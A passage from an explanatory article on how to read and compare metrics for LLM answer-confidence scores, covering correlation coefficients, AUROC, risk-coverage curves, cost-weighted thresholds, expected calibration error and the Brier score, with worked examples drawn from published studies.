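There is therefore no fixed cut-off for a "good" r. A tool with r = 0.50 on a model that is right half the time has a d of 1.15, while a tool with r = 0.40 on a model that is right 95% of the time has a d of 2.00. A cut-off of 0.50 would reject the second tool, even though it separates right answers from wrong ones better.

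The usual labels for correlations, which call an r of 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large, don't help either. They come from the statistician Jacob Cohen. According to McGrath and Meyer, he meant these values for a different coefficient, and the equivalents for the point-biserial correlation are 0.10, 0.24 and 0.37 if the two groups are equal in size. These equivalents don't hold for unequal groups. Metsämuuronen (2026) shows in *General formulae for transforming Pearson’s r to the scale of Cohen’s d* that an r of 0.25 corresponds to a Cohen's d of 0.52 when the groups are equal and 1.18 when they split 95 to 5.

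### Rank correlations and ties

Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its rank and then applies the Pearson formula. Answers with equal scores share the average of their ranks. In the ten-answer example, the right answers have a mean rank of 7.5 and the wrong ones have a mean rank of 3.5. Spearman's correlation is 0.70, almost the same as r.

Spearman's correlation and r can differ much more. Suppose all ten answers are ten tokens long and each score is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. A second tool reports the probability of the whole answer, which is the first tool's score to the tenth power. The order of the answers stays the same, so Spearman's correlation stays at 0.70, but r falls from 0.71 to 0.55.

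Kendall's correlation (τ) compares answers two at a time. Of the 25 pairs that contain one right and one wrong answer, the right answer scores higher in 22 and lower in 2, and the scores tie in 1. The simplest version, τ-a, divides the difference between 22 and 2 by all 45 possible pairs, which gives 0.44. But 20 of those pairs have two right or two wrong answers, so even a perfect tool would reach only 25/45, or 0.56. τ-b corrects for ties and gives 0.61. Readers can't tell which version was used if a report gives only the name "Kendall's τ".

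The highest possible Spearman and τ-b correlations still depend on accuracy. In a large set without tied scores, the highest possible Spearman correlation is 0.87 at 50% accuracy and 0.38 at 95%. For τ-b, the limits are 0.71 and 0.31. AUROC removes this dependence by comparing only pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer.

Tied scores are common, especially when models state their own confidence. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven models rate texts on topics such as climate risk. About 30% of the stated confidences were exactly 0.80, and more than 80% were between 0.70 and 0.95.

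A narrow range of scores does not by itself lower the correlation, because the formula divides by s. Lee's claim that a model with nearly constant confidence cannot show a strong correlation with correctness is therefore not quite right, and the scores of 0.51 and 0.49 are a counterexample. However, giving many answers the same score can limit r. If 90% of answers score 0.8 and the rest score 0.6, r cannot exceed 0.33 for a model with 50% accuracy. For a model with 90% accuracy, r could reach 1 if the low scores fell on exactly the wrong answers.

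Ties can also raise the correlation. Suppose the tool in the ten-answer example reported only "high" for scores above 0.55 and "low" for the rest. All five right answers and one wrong one would be rated "high", and r, Spearman's correlation and τ-b would all be 0.82, higher than with the original scores. With a cutoff of 0.85, all three would be 0.50. A developer who tries several cutoffs and reports the best result can therefore raise the correlation without improving the tool.

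### Reading a published coefficient: TrustScore

Papers in this field rarely report correlation coefficients. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys 146 papers on predicting correctness, of which 81 report only measures of ranking, such as AUROC. The survey lists Pearson and Spearman correlations for cases where correctness can be partial, such as the share of true claims in a biography.

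*TrustScore* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was an early exception that used right-or-wrong labels. It tested a tool on 1,000 questions from five public question sets and three models, FLAN-T5, LLaMA and GPT-3.5. Two people labelled the 3,000 answers, using web searches to catch mistakes in the answer keys.

The basic score, TrustBC, checks whether a model sticks to its answer. The model gets a multiple-choice question whose options are its own answer, three altered versions of it and "none of the above". The score is 1 if the model picks its own answer in every round, for up to ten rounds, and 0 otherwise. A fuller score, TrustOV, also checks the answer against passages from Wikipedia and takes one of six values from 0 to 1.

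| Score | FLAN-T5 | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustBC (consistency only) | 0.313 | 0.133 | 0.353 |
| Wikipedia check only | 0.593 | 0.533 | 0.449 |
| TrustOV (both) | 0.613 | 0.539 | 0.484 |

Zheng and colleagues describe the correlations as strong. How strong they are depends on the accuracy of the three models, which the paper doesn't give. The correlation for GPT-3.5 is 0.353. If half its answers were right and half got a score of 1, then about 68% of the answers with a score of 1 were right, against 32% of those with a score of 0. If 80% were right and 80% got a score of 1, the same correlation would give 87% and 52%. A user would treat a score of 0 very differently in the two cases.

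The comparison between models is also uncertain. Zheng and colleagues suggest that TrustBC did worse on LLaMA because LLaMA had no fine-tuning, extra training that might make a model more consistent. Differences in accuracy could have contributed but are unlikely to explain the whole gap. With d held fixed, the correlation would fall from 0.353 to 0.133 only if LLaMA had answered about 3% or about 97% of the questions correctly.

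Comparisons within one model are more reliable, because every score is tested on the same answers, with the same accuracy. They show that most of TrustOV's correlation comes from Wikipedia, because adding the consistency check raised r by only 0.006 to 0.035. Some of the questions came with a matching Wikipedia article in their original dataset, so finding evidence was probably easier than it would be in a company's contracts. BARTScore and GPTScore, the rival scores that used neither an answer key nor retrieved evidence, had slightly negative correlations of −0.06 to −0.15. TrustBC had higher correlations than both on all three models, but the paper doesn't compare it with answer length or the model's own stated confidence.

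## How well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones

Studies of trustworthiness scores often discuss correlation but report AUROC. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) write that one method can improve "correlation with correctness", but their tests measure AUROC and calibration. The reason is practical, because a user who sends the lowest-scoring answers to a person needs the tool to rank answers correctly, and AUROC measures only the ranking. AUROC also needs no threshold, and it doesn't shift with the model's accuracy as the correlation coefficient r does.

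### Counting the pairs

AUROC is the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher, with a tie counting as half. The ten-answer example, where the wrong answers scored 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, has 25 right–wrong pairs.

| Score of the right answer | Wrong answers below it | Tied | Above it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
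| 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The points add up to 22.5, so AUROC is 22.5/25 = 0.90.

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 rather than 0, so the same ranking looks more impressive as an AUROC than as a correlation. The rescaling 2·AUROC − 1 puts guessing at 0, perfect ranking at 1 and perfectly reversed ranking at −1. Here it gives 0.80, which equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, (22 − 2)/25. Statisticians call this number Somers' D or the rank-biserial correlation. A developer could truthfully report an AUROC of 0.90, a rank-biserial correlation of 0.80 or a Pearson correlation of 0.71 for the same ten answers.

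The full name, "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", refers to a graph. A tester lowers a threshold from the highest score to the lowest and plots, at each step, the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under that curve equals the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counted as half.

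### Why accuracy drops out

Every pair contains one right and one wrong answer, however rare wrong answers are. If the scores of right and wrong answers form two equally wide bell curves whose means are d standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. Accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. With d = 1.5, AUROC is 0.86 at every accuracy, unlike r.

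Hobelsberger and colleagues have a real example. They scored the answers of a small Llama model by the probability of the whole answer. AUROC was 0.84 on TriviaQA, on the maths problems of GSM8K and on SQuAD, a reading test, although the model's accuracy was 61%, 69% and 89%. Under the bell-curve assumption, r would be about 0.57 on TriviaQA and 0.40 on SQuAD. (The paper states that such measures cannot exceed the model's accuracy. That is wrong for AUROC, as its own TriviaQA result shows.)

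The calculation of this ranking measure doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, but harder questions can change the trustworthiness scores themselves. On a set of yes/no questions, the same method reached only 0.67.

### From ranking to checking: 1,000 answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. A tool's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves, with the mean for right answers 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for wrong ones. AUROC is then 0.86 and r is 0.41. To catch 80 of the 100 errors, the user must set the threshold 0.84 standard deviations above the mean score of the wrong answers, which is 0.66 below the mean score of the right ones. The tool then also flags about 25.5% of the right answers, or about 230.

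A person now has 310 answers to check. The 690 that go through unread contain 20 errors, an error rate of 2.9% instead of 10%. Checking 310 answers at random would have caught about 31 errors and left the rate among the unread answers at 10%.

Recall is the share of all errors that the tool flags, here 80%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are errors, here 80 out of 310, or 26%. The next table keeps recall at 80% and varies AUROC, again with bell curves of equal width.

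| AUROC | Right answers flagged | Total to check | Precision | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 720 | 800 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.70 | 486 | 566 | 14% | 4.6% |
| 0.80 | 327 | 407 | 20% | 3.4% |
| 0.86 | 230 | 310 | 26% | 2.9% |
| 0.90 | 149 | 229 | 35% | 2.6% |
| 0.95 | 62 | 142 | 56% | 2.3% |

With an AUROC of 0.70, the person would have to read more than half of the answers. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of 0.693 for a score computed from a model's hidden states, which they call a substantial gain over the 0.578 for token probabilities. The gain is real, but the person would still have to read about as many answers as in the second row.

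AUROC also doesn't reflect how precision drops when errors are rare. If 990 of the 1,000 answers were right, the tool with an AUROC of 0.86 would have a precision of only 3% at the same recall.

### Does 17% of the variance make the tool useless?

A tool can be useful even if its scores explain little of the variance in accuracy. Here the correlation is 0.41, so the scores explain only 17% of the variance (0.41 squared). Yet a person who uses them to choose which answers to read catches 80% of the errors by reading 31% of the answers.

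Del Giudice (2021) points out that explained variance, the square of a correlation, is in squared units and relates to the real-world effect in a highly nonlinear way, so it can make researchers dramatically underestimate the effect. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, call squaring correlations misleading and propose judging an effect by its concrete consequences or against well-understood benchmarks. For a trustworthiness score, these consequences are the number of errors caught and the number of answers read.

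When scores follow a bell curve and 90% of answers are right, the correlation can't exceed 0.58, so even a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one would "explain" only 34% of the variance.

A correlation of 0.41 does not prove that a tool is useful. If the model is right only half the time, this r corresponds to a d of 0.90 and an AUROC of 0.74. Among 1,000 answers, the tool would have to flag about 640 to catch 80% of the 500 errors, and 28% of the remaining 360 would still be wrong, a result few companies would accept.

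### What the average over thresholds hides

AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a user sets only one, and a detector with a good AUROC can perform badly at that threshold. *REALIS* (2026), a paper on a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports that the detector LASTED has an AUROC of 0.81 but catches only 12% of generated images at the default threshold of 0.5, because it scores almost all images, real and generated, below 0.5. Its ranking is still usable, and a threshold chosen on labelled examples would recover much of its value.

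Mixing tasks can also change AUROC. Suppose a tool gives right answers 0.9 and wrong ones 0.8 on invoices, and 0.6 and 0.5 on contracts. AUROC is 1 on each task. If a test has equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each task, the combined AUROC is only 0.75, because right answers on contracts score below wrong answers on invoices. A user who sets one threshold for both tasks gets the combined performance.

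In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested scores for function calls, the commands through which a model operates other software, on eight models. Average token probability had a mean AUROC of 0.74 on each of two tasks, but a slightly lower 0.71 on the two combined. Combining the tasks raised the AUROC of output length from 0.58 and 0.55 to 0.64, probably because the task with longer outputs was also the harder one.

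The precision–recall curve accounts directly for false alarms by plotting precision against recall as the user flags more answers. The area under it is often reported alongside AUROC. However, this area is not fixed for a useless score. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that a tool giving every answer the same score gets an area equal to the error rate.

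The area under the precision–recall curve can easily mislead a reader who doesn't know the error rate. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tested a method called RadFlag on the answers of MedGemma-4B, a medical model that reads images. The area was 0.73, but a constant score would have reached 0.765 because 76.5% of the model's answers contained hallucinations. AUROC was 0.37, so the method tended to rank the answers the wrong way round.

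### Risk and coverage

Many users want to know how many answers they can accept without review if at most 3% of those may be wrong. They can read this from the risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the answers kept (risk) against the share of answers kept (coverage). In the 1,000-answer example, risk falls from 10% at full coverage to 5.6% at 89% coverage, 2.9% at 69% and 1.2% at 40%.

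The area under this curve (AURC) condenses it into one number, with lower values being better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the formula

AURC = (1/N) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N),

where N is the number of answers and R_i is the error rate among the i answers with the highest scores. For the ten-answer example, AURC is 0.24, if one averages over the two possible orders of the tied answers. A perfect ranking would get 0.18 and a random one 0.50. Perfection doesn't give 0, because the model's errors have to come in somewhere as coverage approaches 100%.

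AURC depends heavily on the model's accuracy. Lower values are better, but random scores on a model that is right 90% of the time have an expected AURC of 0.10, while a good tool on a model that is right half the time gets 0.24. Ye and colleagues therefore subtract the AURC of a perfect ranking and divide by the difference between the random and perfect values, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is random. The ten-answer example gets 0.19 on this scale.

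The area still averages over thresholds. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) adds a check at particular settings. The tester tunes the threshold for a target error rate, such as 5%, then measures how far the actual error rate on the test set is from that target. A buyer who has promised a customer a certain error rate needs this figure more than any area measure.

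### What a missed error costs

Suppose a missed error costs k times as much as a needless review of a right answer. The cost of a threshold, counted in needless reviews, is then

cost = k × (missed errors) + (right answers flagged).

With k = 10, the threshold in the 1,000-answer example gives a total penalty of 10 × 20 + 230 = 430, compared with 1,000 for checking nothing and 900 for checking everything. This is close to the best threshold for that k. With k = 1, the best threshold flags only about 36 answers, 24 of them errors. With k = 100, it flags about 820, so the tool saves little work compared with reading everything.

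A user who knows the probability that each answer is right doesn't need to search for a threshold. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, give a right answer a reward of 1, a wrong one a penalty of t/(1 − t) and a withheld one 0. Accepting an answer is then at least as good on average as withholding it exactly when its probability of being right is at least t. Withholding a right answer forfeits 1, so the penalty corresponds to k, and k = 10 means accepting only answers that are at least 91% likely to be right. A user who has only a ranking, however good, doesn't know these probabilities and must test thresholds on labelled answers.

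Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, do this for content moderation, where a model decides whether posts break the rules. They choose the threshold with the lowest cost on 20% of the training data and apply it unchanged to the test data. Unlike the formula above, theirs includes a cost for every review, about 0.64 times the cost of a missed error. It also mistakenly subtracts the cost of a missed error for each error caught, in addition to adding it for each one missed. This in effect counts a missed error twice and makes the chosen threshold more cautious than the stated costs justify.

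The best tool, and not only the best threshold, can change with k. Suppose two tools each give only the verdicts "high" and "low" on the same 1,000 answers:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged, out of 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Right answers flagged, out of 900 | 18 | 378 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| r | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Cost when k = 2 | 118 | 398 |
| Cost when k = 15 | 768 | 528 |

Tools A and B have the same AUROC, but Tool A has a clearly stronger correlation, which "explains" 33% of the variance compared with 8% for Tool B. Tool A is cheaper when k is below 9, and Tool B is cheaper when k is above 9. Despite its weaker correlation, Tool B is the better choice for a user who must avoid missing errors.

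In practice the differences are usually smaller. Ye and colleagues compared the probability of a single output with a version of semantic entropy, which needs ten more samples. The median difference in AUROC across the eight models favoured the single-output score on all ten sets of tasks. They also measured how much of the achievable error reduction each score delivers if the user rejects up to 30% of outputs. On this measure, semantic entropy did better on all eight sets where the request could be fulfilled. On the four basic tasks combined, it delivered 43% of the achievable reduction, against 40% for the single-output score. The margin is within the statistical error and the eight sets overlap, so this is weak evidence for semantic entropy, but a developer could still name a different winner by choosing a different measure. However, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation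 Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found an almost perfect correlation between AUROC and a measure of this kind, so on some benchmarks the choice of measure hardly matters.

### When a score carries little information

Some scores fail at every threshold. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Srey, Nguyen and colleagues gave a mathematical account of one way this happens, which they call proxy failure. The proxy is the model's behaviour, which most scores measure in place of correctness.

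Their proposition uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing the score reduces one's uncertainty about whether the answer is right. It is 0 when score and correctness are unrelated. In words, the proposition is that a score with little information about correctness must have an AUROC close to 0.5. As a formula,

|AUROC − 0.5| ≤ √( I / (2p(1 − p)) ),

where I is the mutual information (in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms) and p is the model's accuracy. The proof has two steps. The distance of AUROC from 0.5 cannot exceed the largest difference between the shares of right and wrong answers that fall in any one range of scores or combination of ranges. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then limits that difference by the mutual information.

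With I = 0.005, AUROC must lie between 0.40 and 0.60 at 50% accuracy and between 0.33 and 0.67 at 90% accuracy. At 50% accuracy, the bound no longer rules out any AUROC once I reaches 0.125, about 18% of the most information a score could carry.

Srey and colleagues also prove that entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's token probabilities are, can fail this way. In their example, a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer at a single word, with equal probability, and gives every other word a probability of 1. Entropy is the same for both answers, so it can't be used to rank the right one above the wrong one. The proof doesn't show that this failure is common.

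The experiment covered ten scores, three sets of factual questions and five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 150 AUROCs, 32 were below 0.5. Results for the same score also varied widely. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, the probability of the whole answer had an AUROC of 0.87 with Ministral-3-8B and 0.33 with Qwen-3-4B.

However, many of these failures occur even though the score is informative. The lowest AUROC, 0.175, comes from using Gemma-2-9B on PopQA with CoE-C, a score based on how the hidden state changes from layer to layer. By the proposition, an AUROC this far from 0.5 requires a fair amount of information. The score tended to rank wrong answers above right ones, and reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.825. *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) explains its own AUROCs below 0.5 in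 the same way, having found that several methods assigned less uncertainty to errors, on average, than to correct cases.

Srey and colleagues propose a remedy, which is to train a very small neural network on labelled answers to convert a score into a probability of being right. For CoE-C on PopQA, the converted score reached 0.822, almost exactly what reversing the original score would give. Semantic entropy with Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, went from 0.49 to 0.75. Reversal would have given only 0.51, so accuracy must have been related to the score without rising or falling steadily with it, as in the earlier example of a tool with only three scores. P(True) with Gemma-2-9B on the same questions stayed at 0.48 after conversion, as one would expect of a score that holds little information about accuracy.

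An AUROC near 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that a score carries no information about correctness, because the converse of the proposition doesn't hold. But recovering hidden information takes labelled answers, preferably many from the same kind of question. With Ministral-3-8B, converting the scores with only eight labelled answers from PopQA lowered the average AUROC on PopQA by 51 points out of 100, while using 128 left it about the same. Training the conversion on SciQ and applying it to PopQA lowered the average by 6 points.

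## Whether a score can be read as a probability

A score of 0.8 looks like an 80% chance that the answer is right. It is one only if the score is calibrated, which means that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right, and likewise for every other score. In symbols, with S for the score and Y = 1 for a right answer,

P(Y = 1 | S = c) = c for every score c that the tool gives.

A score can rank answers perfectly without being calibrated. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and a tool scores every right answer 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.90. Its AUROC and r are both 1, but its scores can't be read as probabilities, because none of the answers scored 0.90 are right. A tool that scored all 100 answers 0.80 would be calibrated but wouldn't rank them at all.

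A tool that gives all 100 answers a score of 0.80 is calibrated, because 80% of them are right, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it doesn't help the user choose which answers to check. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) uses the same kind of constant score to show that calibration alone isn't enough.

The correlation r cannot detect overconfidence. In the ten-answer example, dividing every score by 10 left r unchanged. Adding a constant to every score also leaves r unchanged, because it moves both means equally and does not change the spread. A developer could add 0.25 to every score, provided that none passes 1, and report the same correlation. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC.

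### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester groups the answers into bins by score and finds the absolute difference between each bin's average score and its share of correct answers. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about financial documents, three times each, and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. These are the results for Claude Fable 5 when it had only the relevant documents:

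| Stated confidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap | Answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–59 | 1 | 0.400 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.60 |
| 60–79 | 5 | 0.712 | 0.800 | 0.088 | 0.44 |
| 80–89 | 20 | 0.862 | 0.650 | 0.212 | 4.24 |
| 90–100 | 97 | 0.945 | 0.948 | 0.003 | 0.29 |

The last column adds up to 5.57, and dividing by 123 answers gives Fable 5 an ECE of about 0.045. All 123 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers fell in the top bin. Their mean confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right, so its ECE is 0.156. When the models had to find the evidence in the full set of documents, ECE rose to about 0.10 for Fable 5 and 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The grading program sometimes marked a right answer wrong because of its format ("$8.4M" for "$8.4 million"), so both models were probably somewhat less overconfident than measured here.

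ECE depends on where the tester draws the bins, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose 50 answers score 0.65 and 40 of them are right, while another 50 score 0.75 and 30 of them are right. In a single bin, the average score and the share of right answers are both 0.70, so ECE is 0. Splitting that bin at 0.70 leaves a gap of 0.15 in each half, so ECE is 0.15. Real differences tend to be smaller. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports ECE values from 0.133 to 0.156 for a model called Laya under five binning rules. Laya's original scores had a higher ECE than two recalibrated versions under every rule.

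Chance also inflates ECE when bins are small. Even if a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, a bin of ten answers with that score will on average have a gap of about 0.10 between score and accuracy, and a bin of 100 will have a gap of about 0.03. Two ECEs from tests of very different sizes are therefore not comparable.

A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that confidence scores help identify wrong answers. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence produces a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. For example, a model that is right 97% of the time and always reports 100% confidence has an ECE of only 0.03, even though it gives every answer the same score.

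### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the score and the label, so a right answer scored 0.9 contributes 0.01 and a wrong one contributes 0.81. Lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To compute reliability and resolution, the tester groups answers with the same score. Reliability is the average squared difference between a group's score and its share of correct answers, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's share of correct answers and the model's overall accuracy, p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which depends only on the model.

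| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool (0.99 or 0.90) | 0.162 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.162 |
| Constant tool (always 0.80) | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

The two tools have almost the same Brier score, although the narrow tool ranks answers perfectly and the constant tool doesn't rank them at all. Changing the narrow tool's scores from 0.99 to 1 and from 0.90 to 0 would reduce its Brier score to 0. The constant tool can't be corrected this way because it gives every answer the same score.

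The split also helps in interpreting published results. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. But Gemini was right more often (82.7% against 76.0%), so it started with less uncertainty (0.143 against 0.182). Opus's stated confidence removed about 44% of its uncertainty, and Gemini's removed 28%. The paper calls Opus the best-calibrated model based on its Brier score, but that score also depends on ranking and accuracy. GPT-5 had a slightly lower ECE than Opus (0.067 against 0.069), though the difference is well within the variation between runs.

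### What r becomes when a score is calibrated

For a calibrated score, r has a simple formula. Calibration means that the average label among answers with score S is S itself, which has two consequences:

1. The average score equals the model's accuracy, p.
2. The average of S·Y equals the average of S². The covariance of score and label is therefore the average of S² minus p², which is the variance of the scores.

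The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. The standard deviation of the labels is √(p(1 − p)), so

r = SD(S)² / (SD(S) · √(p(1 − p))) = SD(S) / √(p(1 − p)).

The variance of a calibrated score equals its resolution, because the share of right answers among those given the same score equals that score. So r² is resolution divided by uncertainty.

A calibrated score can therefore have a high r only if it varies a lot. For r to be 1, the variance of the scores has to reach p(1 − p). Scores between 0 and 1 with mean p have that variance only if every score is 0 or 1. If they are also calibrated, every correct answer scores 1 and every incorrect answer scores 0. Any score in between, such as 0.7 for answers that are correct 70% of the time, brings r below 1.

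Suppose a calibrated tool's scores are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. Accuracy is then 75%. The standard deviation is 0.144 for the scores and √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433 for correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Dividing the first by the second gives a correlation, r, of 0.33. Right answers score 0.78 on average and wrong ones 0.67. (For any calibrated score, the gap between these means equals r², here 0.11.) Each score is exactly the probability that its answer is right, and AUROC is 0.72, but a reader who expects wrong answers to score near 0 would think the tool had failed.

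### Correlating the averages of bins

Now suppose the tester sorts the same answers into five bins, from 0.5–0.6 up to 0.9–1, and correlates each bin's average score with its share of right answers. The average scores are 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and the shares of right answers match them, apart from chance variation. The five points lie on a straight line, so the correlation is 1.

Both correlations are correct, but the 0.33 over single answers measures how well the score predicts whether an answer is right, while the 1 over bin averages measures whether accuracy rises steadily with the score. Even a nearly useless tool can get a 1 over bin averages. If a calibrated tool's scores are spread evenly from 0.70 to 0.80, r over single answers is only 0.07, but with enough answers the correlation of the bin averages is still 1. It would also stay at 1 if the tool added 0.15 to every score,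 so a correlation of 1 doesn't show that a tool is calibrated.

A published "correlation with accuracy" may be of the second kind, calculated from group averages. Zenn and Geiping's coefficients come from the averages of ten groups. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) bases its "strong positive relationship" between confidence and accuracy on a plot of bin averages. Cleanlab's phrase "correlate well" could refer to either kind. Psychologists who study eyewitness confidence have argued over the difference for decades.

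### The letters in "enter"

In the 2024 demonstration, the correct answer about "enter" scored 0.63, which MIT Technology Review took as a reason not to trust it. But if the score was calibrated, 63% of answers with that score are correct, as this one was.

Under the threshold rule given earlier, a user should accept this answer, which has a 63% chance of being correct, if a missed error is less than 1.7 times as bad as a needless check (0.63/0.37). NVIDIA's integration of TLM has a default threshold of 0.6, so the answer would have passed.

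One answer also provides almost no evidence about calibration. A right answer scored 0.63 would be unsurprising whether answers with that score are right 50%, 63% or 95% of the time. A single answer can refute only a score of exactly 0 or 1, such as the 1.00 that BSDetector would give a model that keeps naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. A tester would need about 90 answers scored near 0.63 to estimate the share that are right to within ten percentage points.

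Cleanlab's guidance for TLM also gives reason to doubt that 0.63 was meant as a probability. It tells users not to compare the size of scores across TLM's quality settings, because the range may differ, and says that only the ranking is comparable. If the scores were calibrated, 0.63 would mean the same thing under every setting.

In February 2026, *On Calibration of Large Language Models* introduced a distinction that applies to a model whose answer changes between tries, as ChatGPT's did. Response calibration compares a score with whether the model's one answer was correct. Capability calibration compares the score with the model's success rate on that question over many tries.

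Suppose a model answers "once" in 63% of tries and "twice" in the rest. The ideal capability score is then 0.63, whichever answer comes up. The ideal response score is 1 for "once" and 0 for "twice". The paper proves that these scores minimise the two corresponding versions of the Brier score, and that the expected values of the two versions differ by the variance of correctness. Here a constant 0.63 has a capability Brier score of 0 and an expected response Brier score of 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.23. (It is still calibrated in the ordinary sense, since 63% of the tries are right. It just doesn't separate the right tries from the wrong ones.)

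The two targets also differ in practice. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question. Among the TriviaQA questions that one small model got wrong on a single try, its success rates ranged from 0 to 1.

So 0.63 may have been an excellent estimate of how often the model gets the question right, but a mediocre guide to whether this particular answer was correct. NVIDIA's documentation allows for both readings, describing a low score as a sign of either a bad answer or a complex prompt that the model may have answered correctly this time but could get wrong on the next run. Someone deciding whether to automate a task needs the success rate, while someone reading a single answer needs to know whether that answer is correct.

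### How well calibrated current models are

LLMs usually state more confidence than their accuracy justifies, and the gap depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, most from 2024 and 2025, in a preregistered study, meaning they fixed their analyses in advance. The models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic questions from a law-school admission test, where accuracy was about 59%, but nearly all were underconfident on school science questions and reading passages, where they did very well.

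The study also included a test with known probabilities. Given a person's sex and current age, the models guessed the age at which the person would die and stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true chance comes from US life tables, so the test needs no answer key or judge. For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34%, against a true chance of about 10%. On the test as a whole, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037 for the five models sold as reasoning models and 0.150 for the six chat models.

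A developer can make the same model look overconfident, underconfident or about right by choosing harder or easier questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ECE of 0.086 on ConfidenceBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, its calibration error was 0.50 and its accuracy was 46%, according to Scale AI's February 2026 figures, reproduced in *Humanity's Last Exam* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Scale AI uses a root-mean-square error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging and so gives large gaps more weight. But a root-mean-square gap of 0.50 implies an average gap of at least 0.25, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole difference. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of it, since the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

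Calibration also differs a good deal between models on the same questions. On ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.344 and a Brier score of 0.367. It would have had a better Brier score, 0.247, if it had always stated its average accuracy, 55%, as its confidence. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, had the lowest ECE, 0.053. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that, on a task about mathematical proofs, ECE was 0.12 or 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and more than 0.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and a version of DeepSeek-R1.

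Part of the problem is that models use very few numbers to state their confidence. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that each of six models gave its three most common values in 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, and was right 85% of the time when it did. Asking for confidence on a scale of 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100 made every model's confidence somewhat better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

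### Can calibration wait?

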